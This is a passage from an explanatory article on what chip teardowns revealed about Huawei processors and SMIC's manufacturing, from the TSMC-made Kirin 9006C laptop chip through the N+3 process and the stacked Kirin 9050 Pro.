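The chips may also have been unfit for phones. Huawei could have set them aside during "binning", the sorting of chips by performance and quality after testing (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*). A faulty 5G modem best fits the evidence, because the advertised processor speeds match the Kirin 9000's and Huawei used the Kirin 9000E, which has the same 22 graphics cores as the 9006C, in phones.

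TechInsights' published findings do not show whether the modem is faulty, because measuring a circuit's dimensions does not reveal whether it works. The two explanations are both conjecture, and both could be true, since Huawei could have found the faulty dies before packaging and set them aside for laptops.

### How much of the laptop's chip cost was Chinese

TechInsights later priced the components of another version of the laptop, the L540-011. According to the company's *Huawei Qingyun L540-011 Deep Dive Teardown*, chips from Chinese manufacturers accounted for $108.68 of the laptop's $182.18 chip cost, or about 60%.

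The L540-011 has the same design as the version TechInsights had priced before. Storage accounted for the biggest difference in cost. The L540-011 has 512 GB with memory from the South Korean company SK Hynix, while the earlier version had 256 GB from the American company Western Digital. TechInsights also identified five more Chinese chip brands than in the earlier laptop. It suggested that either Huawei was buying some parts from second suppliers or TechInsights' analysts had become better at recognising the brands.

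TechInsights probably counted the Kirin 9006C as Chinese, though the summary does not include its classification. A processor is usually one of the most expensive chips in a laptop. If TechInsights had classed this one as Taiwanese, the remaining $73.50 would have had to cover it, the SK Hynix memory and every other foreign chip, while the lesser Chinese chips alone came to $108.68. TechInsights also refers to Chinese chip "brands", and the processor's brand is HiSilicon. The 60% is therefore best read as the share of chip spending that went on Chinese-branded chips, probably including a processor made in Taiwan.

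## What later teardowns showed about Chinese chipmaking, 2024 to 2026

The Qingyun L540 was the only product anyone had offered as proof that SMIC could make 5nm chips, so the claim had no physical evidence once TechInsights traced the laptop's processor to TSMC. But the teardown could not rule out that SMIC was developing a 5nm process. Huawei had reason to use up old stock in a laptop either way. Foundries also run test wafers on a new process long before they sell any chips, and a laboratory that buys finished products never sees those wafers.

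### Reactions to the laptop teardown

Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China* (2024) described the result as "quashing talk of another Chinese technological breakthrough". Notebookcheck's *New 5nm Huawei laptop processor is again Taiwan's TSMC chip foundry affair* went further, suggesting that the US embargo on chipmaking equipment still seemed to be holding for processes below 7nm. The laptop was weak evidence for that, because a chip TSMC made in 2020 does not show what SMIC could make with its own equipment in 2023.

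In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was preparing to make 5nm chips for Huawei. People familiar with the plans told the newspaper that SMIC had put together new production lines in Shanghai and would use its existing stock of US and Dutch equipment, according to Asia Financial. Van Gerven's *China gears up for 5nm production* adds that the machines had shipped before export restrictions took effect. SMIC would start with a smartphone processor and, if that succeeded, move on to an AI chip.

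On 12 February, less than six weeks after the laptop teardown, the briefing *China's 5nm chip capability deepens Western concern* (2024) already discussed how SMIC would have to raise yields and cut costs to serve Chinese consumers. The Financial Times had described preparations, so its report did not conflict with the teardown. Phones with 5nm chips did not follow quickly. Huawei's next two phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, still used SMIC's N+2 process, according to STEEL Team and colleagues.

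US officials argued mostly about the 7nm chip in the Mate 60 Pro. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called it "years behind what we have" (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024, *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*). Republican lawmakers wanted to cut Huawei and SMIC off from their American suppliers altogether (South China Morning Post, *Chinese chip maker SMIC 'potentially' broke US law*). US officials were also pressing the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their export controls, especially on the spare parts SMIC needed to keep its existing machines running.

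Both sides of the debate over whether export controls were working could cite the same chip. It was several generations behind TSMC's best, which suggested that the controls were working, but it was also more advanced than they were supposed to allow. The laptop's Kirin 9006C could not settle the debate because TSMC, not a Chinese foundry, had made it.

### A TSMC die in a Huawei AI processor, October 2024

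In October 2024 TechInsights found TSMC silicon in another Huawei product, the Ascend 910B, a processor for AI data centres. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. It also stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in the Ascend.

Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the US changed the foreign direct product rule in 2020. That statement could be literally true if another company placed the order, but it does not explain how the die ended up in a Huawei processor. The US government put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

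Huawei obtained the TSMC silicon in the laptop and the Ascend in different ways. TSMC knew it was making the laptop's chip for Huawei, and the dates fit the savings clause. It made the Ascend dies after the cut-off, for Sophgo rather than Huawei. Its legal position on those dies under the August 2020 rule depended on what it knew about Sophgo's order.

The Ascend case was more serious for export controls because an intermediary could have kept ordering chips until somebody noticed, whereas the laptop chips came from a stock that Huawei could not replenish. The case also made it harder to treat Huawei's AI chips as evidence of SMIC's output without opening them.

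By then, US policy was concentrating on AI chips. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes December 2024 rules that restricted sales to China of advanced high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need in large amounts. According to CSIS, the main targets were designers such as Huawei and the companies that might make their chips, which in China meant "basically just" SMIC.

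### The Kirin X90, June 2025

The 5nm rumours returned in May 2025, when Huawei launched a folding laptop, the MateBook Fold Ultimate Design, with a processor called the Kirin X90. The Standard reported widespread speculation that SMIC had made the chip on N+3, the successor to its N+2 process. This time Huawei had not explicitly claimed an advanced node.

TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that SMIC had made the X90 on N+2, the process it had used for the Mate 60 Pro almost two years earlier. From this one laptop, TechInsights inferred that SMIC had probably not yet developed a 5nm equivalent that it could produce at scale, and called N+3 "elusive". Less than six months later, it found N+3 in a phone. ECIA's average manufacturing times imply that SMIC had started those chips by mid-August 2025, so N+3 was probably already in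 volume production, or within weeks of it, when TechInsights wrote about the X90. TechInsights had identified the X90's process correctly, but that process was weak evidence of what SMIC would soon be able to produce.

### The Kirin 9030 and N+3

The phone was Huawei's Mate 80, which used the Kirin 9030 processor. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) described N+3 as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7nm-class technology and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Two months earlier, China had put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list, which restricts dealings with Chinese organisations.

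In June 2026 STEEL Team and colleagues published measurements from a separate teardown of the Kirin 9030 Pro. For comparison, they also opened a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm process. The table adds Angstronomics' dimensions for N5, the process used to make the L540's chip.

| Dimension | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer, M0 | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | 28 nm |
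| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm | 51 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm | 210 nm |
| Gate pitch × cell height | 13,000 nm² | 13,700 nm² | 10,700 nm² |

N+3's M0 pitch of 32.5 nm attracted attention. It is tighter than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use 18A, Intel's most advanced process. Yet STEEL Team and colleagues put N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, only 5% above N6 (107.7 million) and 38% below the densest version of 18A.

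### Why finer wires did not make a much denser chip

M0 wires connect the transistors inside a standard cell. Finer M0 wires save space only if designers use them to make the cell shorter.

SMIC mostly used N+3's tighter M0 pitch to fit in another wire. An N+3 cell has five M0 tracks between its power lines, while an N6 cell has four. Five tracks at 32.5 nm take up 162.5 nm, and four at 40 nm take up 160 nm, so the tighter pitch saved no height between the power lines. The extra track makes it easier to connect the transistors within a cell. N+3 has the same gate pitch as N6, so its 5% higher density comes from its cells being 5% shorter.

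SMIC reduced the cell height partly by putting the gate's electrical contact directly over the working part of the transistor. In TSMC's N6, the contact is to one side, where it takes up more room.

Intel's 18A process supplies power to the transistors from the back of the chip, which leaves the wiring on the front free for signals. Intel can therefore reach a higher density with wider M0 spacing.

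SMIC's fine wires were also expensive to make. Its DUV machines cannot print a 32.5 nm pitch directly, and the measurements are consistent with self-aligned quadruple patterning. In this method, engineers print lines about 130 nm apart, coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves twice as many lines made of film. They then repeat the process to double the number again. On N6, the same layer needs only double patterning.

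High density did not bring high speed or efficiency either. STEEL Team and colleagues compared the Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core with the one in Apple's M1, a laptop chip that TSMC made on N5 in 2020. The M1 core was 57% faster on integer calculations at a similar power of about 4.5 watts. Some of that gap is due to Apple's better core design, which did 35% more work per clock cycle, so the comparison does not isolate the manufacturing process.

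### Whether N+3 is a 5nm process

*Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025), an article on the trade site Design & Reuse, called N+3 a "5 nm-class node" and cited TechInsights' analysis of the Kirin 9030 as confirmation. TechInsights had confirmed that the chip was made on N+3, but not that N+3 was a 5 nm-class node.

TechInsights' wording contributed to the confusion. In June 2025, before it had a chip to measure, the firm wrote "5nm (N+3)". A week after its December analysis, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) referred to "N+3 performance approaching 5nm-class technology". The following month, it labelled the process 7nm in the title of *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series* (2026).

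Some technical details support the 5nm label. N+3's M0 pitch is closer to N5's than to N6's. SMIC also fits three wires of the next layer, M1, over every two gates, as TSMC does in its N5 family, while N6 has one M1 wire per gate.

Density is the stronger argument against calling N+3 a 5nm process. By gate pitch and cell height, N+3 needs about 21% more area than N5 for the same logic, and only 5% less than N6. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* concluded that the process was most comparable to improved 7nm processes. Tom's Hardware, citing a SemiAnalysis estimate, placed it between 7nm and 5nm and did not consider it a full generational step.

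"Between 7nm and 5nm" describes the measurements well. By the same rough measure of cell area, N+3 is a little over halfway from N+2 to N5. But the label "5nm-class" is wrong if it means comparable to TSMC's N5. In late 2025, SMIC's best process in a commercial product was still less dense than the one TSMC had used for the L540's chip five years earlier.

STEEL Team and colleagues think that SMIC could close this gap without EUV. They estimate that a future N+4 process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as N5, by cutting the cell height to 198 nm and the gate pitch to 54 nm. More wiring layers would need quadruple patterning, and they expect the move to N+4 to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3. They projected these figures from N+3's dimensions, and SMIC has not announced such a process.

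### The stacked Kirin 9050 Pro, autumn 2026

Huawei introduced its next processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 7 September 2026 in a folding phone, the Mate XT 2, and said that it had raised transistor density without relying on a finer process, according to TechNode (2026). It instead stacked two dies face to face, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Dense copper connections between the dies replace some of the longer wires that a flat chip would need.

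Li (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that Huawei claims a 55% increase in transistor density at the same process node. The figures come from a Huawei paper, which gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the Kirin 9030 Pro and 238 million for its successor. TrendForce calculates the gain as 53.5%.

These numbers are not comparable with the usual density figures for a foundry's process. Huawei's 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro is 37% higher than the 113.4 million that STEEL Team and colleagues calculated for N+3. Huawei also measures density over the chip's footprint, so a second layer adds transistors without adding area. The 238 million for two layers works out to 119 million per layer, 23% less than Huawei's figure for the older, single-layer Kirin 9030 Pro.

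Photographs and a teardown published around the beginning of October explain part of that drop. The two dies are the same size, about 121 mm² each, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), which describes photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights. The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open and found that SMIC made the computing die on N+3 and the other on the older N+2, according to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. About 80,000 vertical connections pass through the lower die, and the space around them takes up about 8% of its usable area.

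The evidence for the process nodes is weaker here than for the Kirin 9030. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed them. 凤凰网 took the same attribution from a social media user who had studied Kurnal's photographs. A photograph of a die from above does not resolve the wire pitches that distinguish N+3 from N+2.

How much logic Huawei has folded is also debatable. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate die. Bùi notes the similarity but points out that Huawei's connections are much denser and that each major block spans both dies, with a core's execution units on top and its caches directly underneath.

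Stacking may still make a better phone chip. Huawei claims that, at equal performance, the new chip's graphics unit uses 58% less power and its fast processor cores use 41% less. According to 凤凰网, the research firm Bernstein estimated that Huawei's gap to Apple in mobile chips had narrowed from about four years to three, but warned that yield and heat remained problems for mass production. None of this shows that SMIC has a finer process than N+3.

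### How many chips SMIC can make

A teardown shows that a foundry has made a chip, but not how many it can make or what share of them work. By July 2026, volume and yield were the more pressing questions for China's AI industry. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argued that SMIC's limited 7nm-class capacity was a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group, at the government's direction. That could increase supply and would make controls aimed at SMIC alone less effective.

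Teardowns are better evidence of SMIC's manufacturing technology than its sales are. In November 2026 the company reported record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Ma (2026) reports that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the better-than-expected result to AI-related demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. Foundries generally make such chips on older processes. As of early December, N+3 was still the most advanced SMIC process that a published teardown had identified.
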